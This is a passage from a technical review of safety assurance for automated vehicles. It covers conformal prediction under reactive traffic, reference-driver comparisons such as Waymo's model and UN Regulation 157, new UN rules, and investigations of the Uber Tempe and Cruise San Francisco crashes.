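The calibration data come from encounters with the car's old driving policy. Once the planner uses the tube, the car drives differently, and people respond differently. Suppose the old policy waited for very long gaps, so oncoming drivers held their speed. A policy that accepts shorter gaps turns in front of more of them, and some brake while others speed up to discourage the turn. The new encounters are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the 99 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can collect fresh data under the new policy, but that changes the tube's radius, which changes the policy again.

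Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, get around this by putting a limit on how strongly people can react. Their method works in episodes. In each episode the car carries out one plan many times, and the software computes the radius q that covers the people it met. Before the plan changes, the software widens this radius by

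M = λ × (the largest change in the car's controls at any moment).

Here λ is the response bound, the furthest a person's path can shift per unit of change in the controls. A tube of radius q + M therefore covers people's paths under the new plan, even though the car hasn't driven it yet.

The new plan depends on the new radius, so the software needs M before it can work out M. One version of the method searches for a radius that satisfies both conditions. A faster version assumes that the planner's controls change by at most a fixed amount for each metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by λ gives κ, the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, when the radius changes by 1 metre. If the old radius r is larger than q, the new one is

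(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 metres. It exceeds q by 0.2 metres, which is the reaction that shrinking the radius by 0.8 metres could cause. If q is larger than r, the radius grows to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

Each episode has its own safety guarantee, but the proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3. In that proof, ignoring sampling error, an error in the radius is multiplied by at most 2κ/(1 − κ) from one episode to the next. This factor is 0.67 at κ = 0.25 but 3 at κ = 0.6. The first radius must also be safe before there are any data, so the researchers suggest starting with a very large one.

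They tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car as it came near. The forecast deliberately ignored this reaction. The target was 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, and each episode had 1,000 runs. The tube's radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. Recalibrating in every episode without M made coverage fall almost to zero in the early episodes, and it recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating just once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero. The pedestrian tended to leave the tube by moving away from the car, so low coverage didn't mean that the car kept hitting the pedestrian.

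In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. The researchers set κ to 0.6, too high for their convergence proof to apply, but the radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. There were no collisions with this method or with any of the simpler ones, which the researchers attribute to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions.

The method needs a great deal of data when α is small. To allow for an unlucky sample, the software replaces α with

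ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where δ is the accepted chance of such a sample and N is the number of runs in the episode. In the pedestrian test, this lowers α from 0.1 to 0.061, so the software uses the 939th of the 1,000 scores. But ᾱ must be positive, so N must be larger than ln(1/δ)/2α². With α = δ = 0.01, that is over 23,000 runs per episode. With α = one in a million and the same δ, it is about 2.3 trillion.

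The exact formula needs only 459 runs and 4.6 million runs for the same two targets. The difference arises because the square-root term is the same size in the tail of the distribution as in the middle, although a share near zero varies much less from sample to sample than a share near one half. With that term, the number of runs required therefore grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. This looks fixable, since *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also allows for reactions to updated safety margins, chooses its score from the exact binomial distribution.

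A car that has 10 encounters per mile at 20 miles per hour has 200 an hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would collect 4.6 million encounters in about a day but would need 1,300 years to collect 2.3 trillion. The way the cars drive would have to stay the same throughout.

### How strongly real people respond

The guarantee also requires a valid value of λ, and engineers have no obvious way to get one for real people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for λ that adds up how much a small change could grow from one time step to the next. The result is extremely conservative, even for their simulated pedestrian, whose equation of motion they wrote themselves. If the simulation's units are metres and seconds, and the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a λ of about 190. With that value, changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second could shift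 the pedestrian's path by 190 metres in five seconds, a rate about three times Usain Bolt's top speed.

The researchers accept that the formula can be too conservative, and suggest estimating λ by trying a range of radii and measuring how much the paths change. A simulator can rerun the same pedestrian with the same random numbers and a different car, but nobody can do this on a street. A fleet could choose between two plans at random and compare how people reacted to each, but a third plan might provoke a different reaction.

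People also make decisions that no moderate λ can describe. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb sees the car slow by 0.1 metres per second and decides to cross instead of waiting. After four seconds at 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian is 5.6 metres from where they would have stood, so λ must be at least 56. If a smaller change in speed would also lead them to cross, λ must be larger. The method assumes that small changes in driving cause only small changes in behaviour, which seems wrong for anyone choosing between going and waiting. Engineers could instead set M from what a person can physically do, but the tube would then be about as wide as the worst-case predictions they were trying to avoid.

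Other conformal methods reweight the old data to resemble the new. This requires engineers to know how the two distributions differ, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the methods' limited practical use to the difficulty of measuring this difference.

If people react strongly enough to a predictor, no amount of data is enough for a useful guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, studied systems in which engineers keep retraining a predictor on the behaviour it causes until both the predictor and the behaviour stop changing. They define L as the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the predictor. They proved that if L is 1 or more, no method with a finite sample can guarantee coverage at this stable point in every such environment, unless its prediction sets include every possible outcome.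 If L is below 1, the amount of data required grows with 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as when people don't react, and L = 0.9 about 100 times.

These are worst cases over all possible environments, and the paper's main examples concern bank lending, so a particular street may well be easier. But an engineer can't prove this without measuring how drivers react.

### Recalibration, generated data and whole drives

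Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they don't widen the radius to allow for reactions. They move it most of the way from its old value to the newly calibrated one, collect new data, and stop when the radius barely changes. Their guarantee applies only once the radius has settled, so it doesn't cover earlier encounters. It also covers each of ten prediction steps separately, so the chance of a miss at one or more steps could be higher than the stated figure.

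In a simulation of two vehicles with an allowed miss rate of 15 per cent, calibrating once on 1,000 runs gave a miss rate of 0.3 per cent, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs gave a miss rate of 12.35 per cent and raised the share of successful trips from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent. In a simulation of three vehicles that all used the method, with an allowed miss rate of 10 per cent, the miss rate was 40.4 per cent with a single calibration, 11 per cent with four rounds, and 7.1 per cent when the forecast was also retrained in every round.

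So people's reactions could make an old tube much too wide or much too narrow, and engineers can't tell which without new data. Recalibration may not produce stable radii either. When the researchers continued past the fourth round with three vehicles, without retraining the forecast, the radii began to change again.

Behaviour can also shift for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model to produce forecast errors that match a given condition. The car measures the condition, generates several hundred errors for it and calibrates on those. It then widens the radius to allow for the difference between generated and real errors, which engineers estimate from some real data.

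They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users. The observed condition was the other two's average sideways speed during a short waiting period. They trained the model on five environments and tested it on those and five more. The widened tubes met the 90 per cent target in all ten. When the car couldn't replan along the way, tubes from one fixed calibration often failed, and so did some tubes from generated data without the widening.

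Generating the errors and planning took up to half a second per step, four times the simulation's time step. Generated data also can't solve the problem of rare behaviour. A model can quickly produce a million errors, but checking that its one-in-a-million errors are realistic would presumably take as much real data as calibrating on real drivers directly. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the ego vehicle for future work.

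Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, use recordings of real traffic to calibrate the planner's estimate of how close its chosen path will come to other road users. Each score is the number of metres by which an estimate exceeded the real clearance. Subtracting the k-th score from a new estimate gives a lower limit on the clearance, and the path is certified if this limit is zero or more.

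Because moments from the same drive aren't independent, Chang and Ahmed take the worst score from each drive and treat the whole drive as one sample. This makes α more useful, because it limits the chance of a miss at any scored moment in a drive, however many encounters the drive includes. But in the experiment they scored only one four-second stretch per drive, so the results don't test this advantage.

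The experiment used 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. When the planner relied on a single forecast, the correction was 1.43 metres, 68.7 per cent of paths were certified and coverage was 93.3 per cent. When it averaged the worst tenth of many predicted futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres, 87.3 per cent of paths were certified and coverage was 96.7 per cent. The guarantee is valid with either forecast, but a better forecast makes it more useful.

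With 50 calibration drives per city, the correction for a single forecast ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore. Chang and Ahmed trace the Singapore figure to a few large errors, which suggests how much the correction can depend on which 50 drives are sampled. Even the full 150 calibration drives can't support an α below 1 in 151. The researchers claim no guarantee for a car that keeps replanning as it drives, because that would require calibrating the complete driving policy, including replanning.

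| Method | Tested on | Calibration data | Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Simulated car and pedestrian | 1,000 runs per episode | 90% | At the target |
| Binny and Dixit | Two simulated vehicles | Four rounds of 250 runs | 85% | 87.7% |
| Binny and Dixit | Three simulated vehicles | Four rounds of 250 runs | 90% | 89.0% |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Simulated corridor, ten environments | Generated errors, some real runs | 90% | At the target |
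| Chang and Ahmed | Recorded drives in three cities | 150 drives | 90% | 93.3–96.7% |

None of these experiments involved real people who could react to the vehicle. Their targets also allow one miss in every seven to ten cases, at least 100,000 times the rate of one in a million.

### Coverage for one particular driver

Tubes can meet their coverage target on average even when most of the misses fall on one group. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, imagine a street at night where 90 per cent of the people crossing are sober and 10 per cent are drunk. A method could reach 90 per cent coverage with tubes that contain the path of every sober person but of no drunk person.

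The same problem could affect distracted drivers. Suppose 6.4 per cent of drivers are holding a phone, as in the American in-car recordings, and α is 0.01. If all the misses fall on that group, the tube misses about 16 per cent of them. With α at 0.1, as in most of the experiments above, the tube could miss all of them and still meet its target. Missing these drivers is especially bad because they are also the least likely to brake in time if the ego vehicle makes a mistake.

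Engineers would prefer a guarantee for each driver, given everything the car can observe about the situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes earlier proofs that this is impossible without infinitely wide intervals, unless engineers assume something about how behaviour varies between situations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a version of the theorem, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result differently. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a car never meets exactly the same situation twice. No sample, however large, can rule out that drivers in precisely this situation behave completely differently. A method that guarantees coverage there for every possible distribution therefore needs intervals wide enough to include any behaviour.

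Calibrating each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, can guarantee coverage for a few broad groups. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in crashes, cites mixed results from other fields. Separate calibration restored coverage for a minority class in molecular property prediction and made the prediction sets only modestly larger, but it worked less well in survey research.

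Each group also needs enough data of its own. With α at 0.01, engineers need at least 99 drivers who are holding a phone, so they have to record about 1,550 drivers. With α at one in a million, they would have to record about 15.6 million.

The car must then work out which group the oncoming driver belongs to. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to groups defined by an unobserved trait, by letting a person belong partly to a group. A driver who drifts within the lane might count as 25 per cent a member of the group of phone users. The guarantee would presumably depend on whether that figure is right, and it would still be an average over the group.

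Zhou and colleagues instead adjust the tube as the person moves. It widens after each step that falls outside it and narrows after each step that falls inside. A final calibration on other people's complete paths preserves the average guarantee. This should work well for a drunk pedestrian who weaves from the start, but it helps much less with a driver who is texting at a steady speed and so moves like an attentive one.

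### Risk over many encounters

If α is 0.01 and there are 10 encounters per mile, somebody could leave the tube every 10 miles on average. If p₂, the probability of safety when somebody breaks the assumption, is zero, the lower bound on the probability of safety over 1,000 independent encounters is about 0.00004. Reducing α to one in a million raises that bound to 0.999.

A higher p₂ would raise these bounds, but conformal prediction gives no value for p₂, because the radius is the same whether the drivers outside it are 10 centimetres or 30 metres beyond it.

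All the encounters also share the same calibration sample, so if that sample was unlucky, the tube is too narrow every time. Engineers can protect against this by using a higher-ranked score to set the tube's width. For a miss rate of one in a million, this requires the 4.6 million encounters calculated above. If a software update changes how the car drives, they have to collect those encounters again, unless they can show how much people will react to the change.

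## Comparisons with a model of an attentive human driver

Engineers can look for a value of p₂, the probability that the vehicle stays safe when somebody breaks the contract's assumption, in real crashes, because somebody has usually broken a rule. They can reconstruct a crash in simulation, replace one of the drivers with the automated vehicle and see whether the crash still happens. Because some crashes are easy to avoid and others are unavoidable, they compare the result with a second run in which a reference driver, a computer model of an attentive, competent human, takes the vehicle's place. This model represents the person the vehicle replaces and sets the standard that the vehicle has to meet.

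### A driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or using a phone but still needs time to respond, and the comparison depends heavily on how long that response takes.

In a laboratory, response time is easy to define as the time between a light coming on and a person pressing a pedal. On a road, there is often no such clear signal to measure from. Suppose a car on a side street creeps towards the junction until the driver on the main road realises that it isn't going to stop. Measuring from the first creep makes that driver look slow, but if we measure from when the car crosses the line, the driver may have braked already.

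Waymo's researchers measure response time from the moment the situation becomes surprising, which is when it first contradicts what the driver expected. The driver then revises that expectation as evidence comes in, much as the software in the earlier left-turn example updates its belief about an oncoming driver. One way to measure surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the driver had assigned to the event. An event with a 50 per cent chance has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about 10 bits.

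The researchers fitted a simple version of this idea to crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP2 in-car recordings. The model predicts a driver's response time from how long the evidence takes to build up, measured from the first surprising moment until the conflict is obvious. In an example with invented numbers, the response time might be 0.6 seconds plus 0.7 times the build-up time. If a child runs out from behind a van and the evidence builds up in 0.1 seconds, the response time is 0.67 seconds. If a car drifts across the lane line and the evidence builds up over 1.5 seconds, it is 1.65 seconds.

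This is a clear improvement on a single reaction time for every situation. But the timing of the response now depends on what the driver expected, which the engineer has to decide. A driver who suspects that the creeping car will pull out may already have slowed before anything surprising happens.

### Sixteen fatal crashes

In 2022 Waymo published a comparison based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its cars were operating. Waymo took 16 reconstructed cases in which another road user had started the conflict, and replaced the driver who had to respond with the reference driver and then with its own software. The reference driver avoided 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5 per cent) and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software avoided 12 (75 per cent) and reduced the risk by 93 per cent.

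The software avoided two more crashes than the reference driver. Even if it avoided every crash that the reference driver did, plus those two, two equally good drivers would produce that split in the software's favour a quarter of the time. The injury figures show a larger difference, with the remaining risk falling from 16 to 7 per cent, but they come from the same 16 crashes and depend on a model of how impact speed affects injury.

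The sample includes only fatal crashes and leaves out the many drivers who run a red light and hit nobody, so 75 per cent is not an estimate of p₂ either. Across all violations, p₂ should be much higher. For crashes like these, 12 successes in 16 support a lower limit of only about 52 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Drawing the cases from human crashes also favours the vehicle. In every case a human driver failed to avoid the crash, so replacing that driver can hardly make the outcome worse. The sample can't include situations that people handle without thinking but the software gets wrong, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

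A further difficulty is that the other party's path stays the same whatever the new driver does, as in any replayed recording. The calculated impact speed therefore assumes that the other party doesn't respond to the new driver.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo estimated from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

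These speeds come from Waymo, which didn't explain in its statement how it calculated the 14. They are at least physically plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 14 miles per hour takes 1.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 6 takes 3.2. The extra 2 metres correspond to braking 0.26 seconds earlier, a believable advantage for a computer. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

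A quarter of a second is a small margin, though, and attentive people's response times differ by more than that. With the same braking, a human who responded 0.2 seconds sooner than the model would have hit the child at about 9 miles per hour, and one who responded 0.2 seconds later would not have braked at all before the impact. The figure of about 14 miles per hour is for one ideal driver, and a population of attentive drivers would give a wide range of impact speeds.

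The drivers' starting speed also matters, and the comparison presumably starts both at 17 miles per hour. A careful person who had seen the school and the parked cars might have slowed to 12. With the same braking and response time as the reference driver, that person would have stopped before the point of impact, provided the response time was above about 0.3 seconds. The model is designed to measure how well a driver responds to a conflict, and it doesn't show whether a better driver would have avoided the conflict.

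The US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation within days. It asked, among other things, whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. That seems to be the right question, and we can't answer it by comparing the car with a model driver who approaches at the same speed.

### Two models of the same careful driver

United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original text, available on Lexploria, limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The regulation describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these are meant to separate preventable motorway scenarios, in which the system should avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones.

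*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on cut-ins, in which a slower car from the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle. The simpler model uses fixed thresholds. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. Once the car leaves this zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and its deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

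Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second. It gains 11.5 metres during the model's response time and about 9.5 more before the speeds match. The model can therefore avoid a crash if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left its zone. With a smaller gap, the crash counts as unpreventable.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger from 0 to 1 instead of applying a single cut-off. It predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared when the situation is only uncomfortable and up to 6 when a crash is close.

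Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings. They removed each human driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested started to brake. The table compares the results.

| | Fixed thresholds | Fuzzy logic | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier | – |
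| Other car still in its own lane when braking began | 35% | 71% | 63% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. They happened because the model's response time is fixed, whereas people respond sooner when a situation is more urgent. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts out of a lane 3.5 metres wide at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over.

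The fuzzy model, by contrast, errs by braking too early. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study of everyday motorway traffic in which the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

If the reference driver reacts too slowly, an unsafe vehicle can pass the test because avoidable crashes count as unpreventable. A reference driver that brakes too readily can make the test unfairly strict. For example, it may brake when another car wobbles harmlessly, and so avoid a collision when that car suddenly changes lanes a second later. The crash would then count as preventable under the regulation, although a good human driver would have ignored the wobble and been hit.

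The choice of events also affects this comparison. In a near-crash the human driver avoided a crash, so a model can only match the humans or do worse. The opposite is true of Waymo's fatal crashes. Olleja and colleagues think that selecting near-crashes had little effect, since only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes. But in 14 of the 38 events there would have been no contact even if the driver had done nothing, so the three crashes amount to 13 per cent of the 24 events that required a response. The study also excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event and those who had swerved instead of braking.

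As in Waymo's simulations, the other car followed its recorded path. The study is still strong evidence against the fixed-threshold model, because a competent and careful driver shouldn't crash where 38 ordinary drivers, a third of them under 25, did not.

### What the new UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two much broader sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, both were expected to enter into force in about a month. That was wrong for Regulation 185, which was still listed as a draft in a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The countries in the agreement have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted under the agreement and take effect at the same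 time, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The global regulation comes under a different treaty. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum establishes the regulation by vote, and each country then decides through its own procedures how much of it to put into national law.

Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 uses the same phrase, but Regulation 185 leaves manufacturers to define it. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice and allow for national differences.

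The rules also contain few numerical requirements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a meeting report that describes both texts similarly. Both texts rely mainly on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after approval.

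This avoids writing another badly fitting model into law, which is sensible after the results for Regulation 157. But two manufacturers could meet the same standard with reference drivers that start braking a second apart.

Under the draft global regulation, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which resembles the guarantee in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. That model defines blame with formulas, whereas the UN guidance calls for an investigation. Under a proposed clarification summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer whose vehicle has a collision during testing must analyse the root cause. If the system played a role, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the reasons. A system can play a role without being to blame, so this requirement may catch more failures than a rule about fault.

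The same set of proposals calls for tests that cover a sufficiently broad range of other people's real behaviour in the places where the vehicle will drive. It encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants statistically, but doesn't specify how hard a driver ahead might brake or how often someone might run a light. Another proposal would clarify that the rule against unreasonably disrupting traffic allows normal interactions, such as unprotected turns, even when others have to adjust their speed. The ego vehicle in the left turn may therefore rely on some cooperation from the oncoming driver, although nobody has specified how much.

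Monitoring could eventually supply some of the missing figures. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of warning signs of a crash, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. Distance to the vehicle ahead was best at telling crashes from normal driving. It scored 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Most alarms from such a signal would still be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

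### Better than whom?

A British law of 2024 also requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the law, lists three standards that the Law Commissions, the government's advisers on law reform, had considered. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

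In the SHRP2 recordings, drivers were distracted about half the time, and their crash risk was then roughly twice that of alert, attentive and sober driving. On those figures, distraction alone makes the average driver about 1.5 times as likely to crash as an attentive one, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver and still be much less safe than an attentive one. A standard based on fault has the same weakness as the "G or not A" reading of a contract, since a vehicle could meet it while having any number of crashes that other people cause.

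The Department prefers the careful and competent driver as the standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine that never gets tired, while industry objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The objection is fair, but it applies almost as well to the careful and competent standard, which industry accepts, because Regulation 157 contains two definitions of the careful driver that differ on when to brake. People in the Department's public workshops also found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and described such a driver by behaviour instead of crash statistics. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test.

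The Department observes that one company's "ideal human driver", which is never distracted or fatigued, may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. This model covers attention but leaves out much of what people mean by careful, such as slowing down outside a school.

These comparisons can give a lower bound on safety only if the reference driver's absolute crash rate is also known. If the vehicle avoids as many crashes as the reference driver, its probability of safety is at least as high as that driver's, but only in the scenarios tested. Nobody has measured how often an ideal driver would crash over a million miles, because no such driver exists. Engineers can estimate the rate by simulating the reference driver in a realistic mixture of traffic, but the simulation requires the rates of human violations, which are hard to measure.

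### Checking the person who must take over

Some automated vehicles rely on a fallback user, a person inside who has to take over when the system issues a request. For these vehicles, the new rules need a definition of attentiveness that software can check. Regulation 185 treats the direction of the user's gaze as one sign that the person is "suitably engaged". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 amendment that changed the wording from "a" to "the" driving task relevant area. The accompanying guidance divides this area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough, depending on the situation.

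A camera facing the driver can easily measure gaze direction, but a person can look through the windscreen while thinking about something else. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter test for a meeting in October. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The proposal would also let the user's gaze move between several relevant areas.

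Requiring a response should help for the same reason that nudging another driver does. Suppose 30 per cent of users are inattentive, and that 95 per cent of attentive users and 60 per cent of inattentive ones pass the gaze check. About 21 per cent of those who pass are then inattentive. Suppose users must also respond to a prompt, and that 90 per cent of attentive users and 30 per cent of inattentive ones do so in time. The inattentive share of those who pass both checks is then about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the second result depends on the two checks failing independently.

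The same group proposed that when the handover begins, the vehicle should suspend any activities it offers that are allowed only while the system is driving, and should step up its warnings if the user doesn't re-engage. Music could keep playing. If the user doesn't take over in time, the system would abandon the handover and bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop. The safety of the handover would then depend less on the user, but a car that stops in a motorway lane still depends on the drivers behind it paying attention.

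## Incidents and crash records of vehicles on public roads

A handover fails if the person who must take over isn't watching the road. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down at the centre console. The official files on this crash, and on later ones in San Francisco and Phoenix, are detailed enough to show which assumption failed in each. Crash records for whole fleets seldom show why a vehicle crashed, but they do show how often crashes happen, regardless of whose mistakes caused them.

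### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Shortly before 10 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road where there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigation report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

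| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
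| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the usual goal of objects of that type. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane, while unknown objects had no goal. Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

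The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified her as one. Uber's design had in effect assumed that people cross at crosswalks. The NTSB found that she had broken Arizona law, so a guarantee limited to lawful behaviour would not have covered her. But Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, so the company had good reason to know that people also cross elsewhere.

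A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

When the software identified the woman as being in the car's path, she was about 22 metres away. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in 21 metres, so immediate full braking would have prevented the impact or made it a slow one. Instead, the software delayed braking for a second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

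The operator's streaming account was playing a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres, about ten seconds away at the speed of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

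The protection a backup operator adds depends on how often they watch the road. If the software mishandles 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and the operator misses 1 in 100 of those, both fail for 1 in 100,000 pedestrians. If the operator instead looks down 34 per cent of the time, and misses whatever happens meanwhile, both fail for about 1 in 2,900. The two failure rates may also be linked, because people pay less attention to automation that usually works. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

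Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay, put a second person in the car and limited tests to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving, and found that it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. However, Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and Uber's simulation covered only the crash that prompted the changes.

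### A car that did not turn right

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other driver instead left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

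The false assumption was that a driver in a right-turn lane turns right. The lane made a right turn likely, but the driver's speed should have counted as evidence against one. Taking a corner with a radius of 10 metres at 40 miles per hour requires a sideways acceleration of 32 metres per second squared, roughly four times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to brake to about 20 miles per hour to make the turn.

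Cruise argued that its software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to end in a serious collision. That defence is reasonable if the software's prediction of the other car's path was reasonable, but the recall report acknowledges that the software may not have predicted the path correctly or reacted quickly enough when it changed. The police found the other driver most at fault, which is compatible with NHTSA's statement, reported by Euronews (2022), that an improper response by the automated system can increase the risk of a crash. A planner that assumed lawful behaviour might have made the same mistake, because going straight on from a turn lane is illegal.

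Cruise first stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where it drove. On 6 July it installed new software on all 80 affected systems and determined that this version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise filed a recall notice later. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that NHTSA suggested the filing and that the company agreed in deference to the agency.

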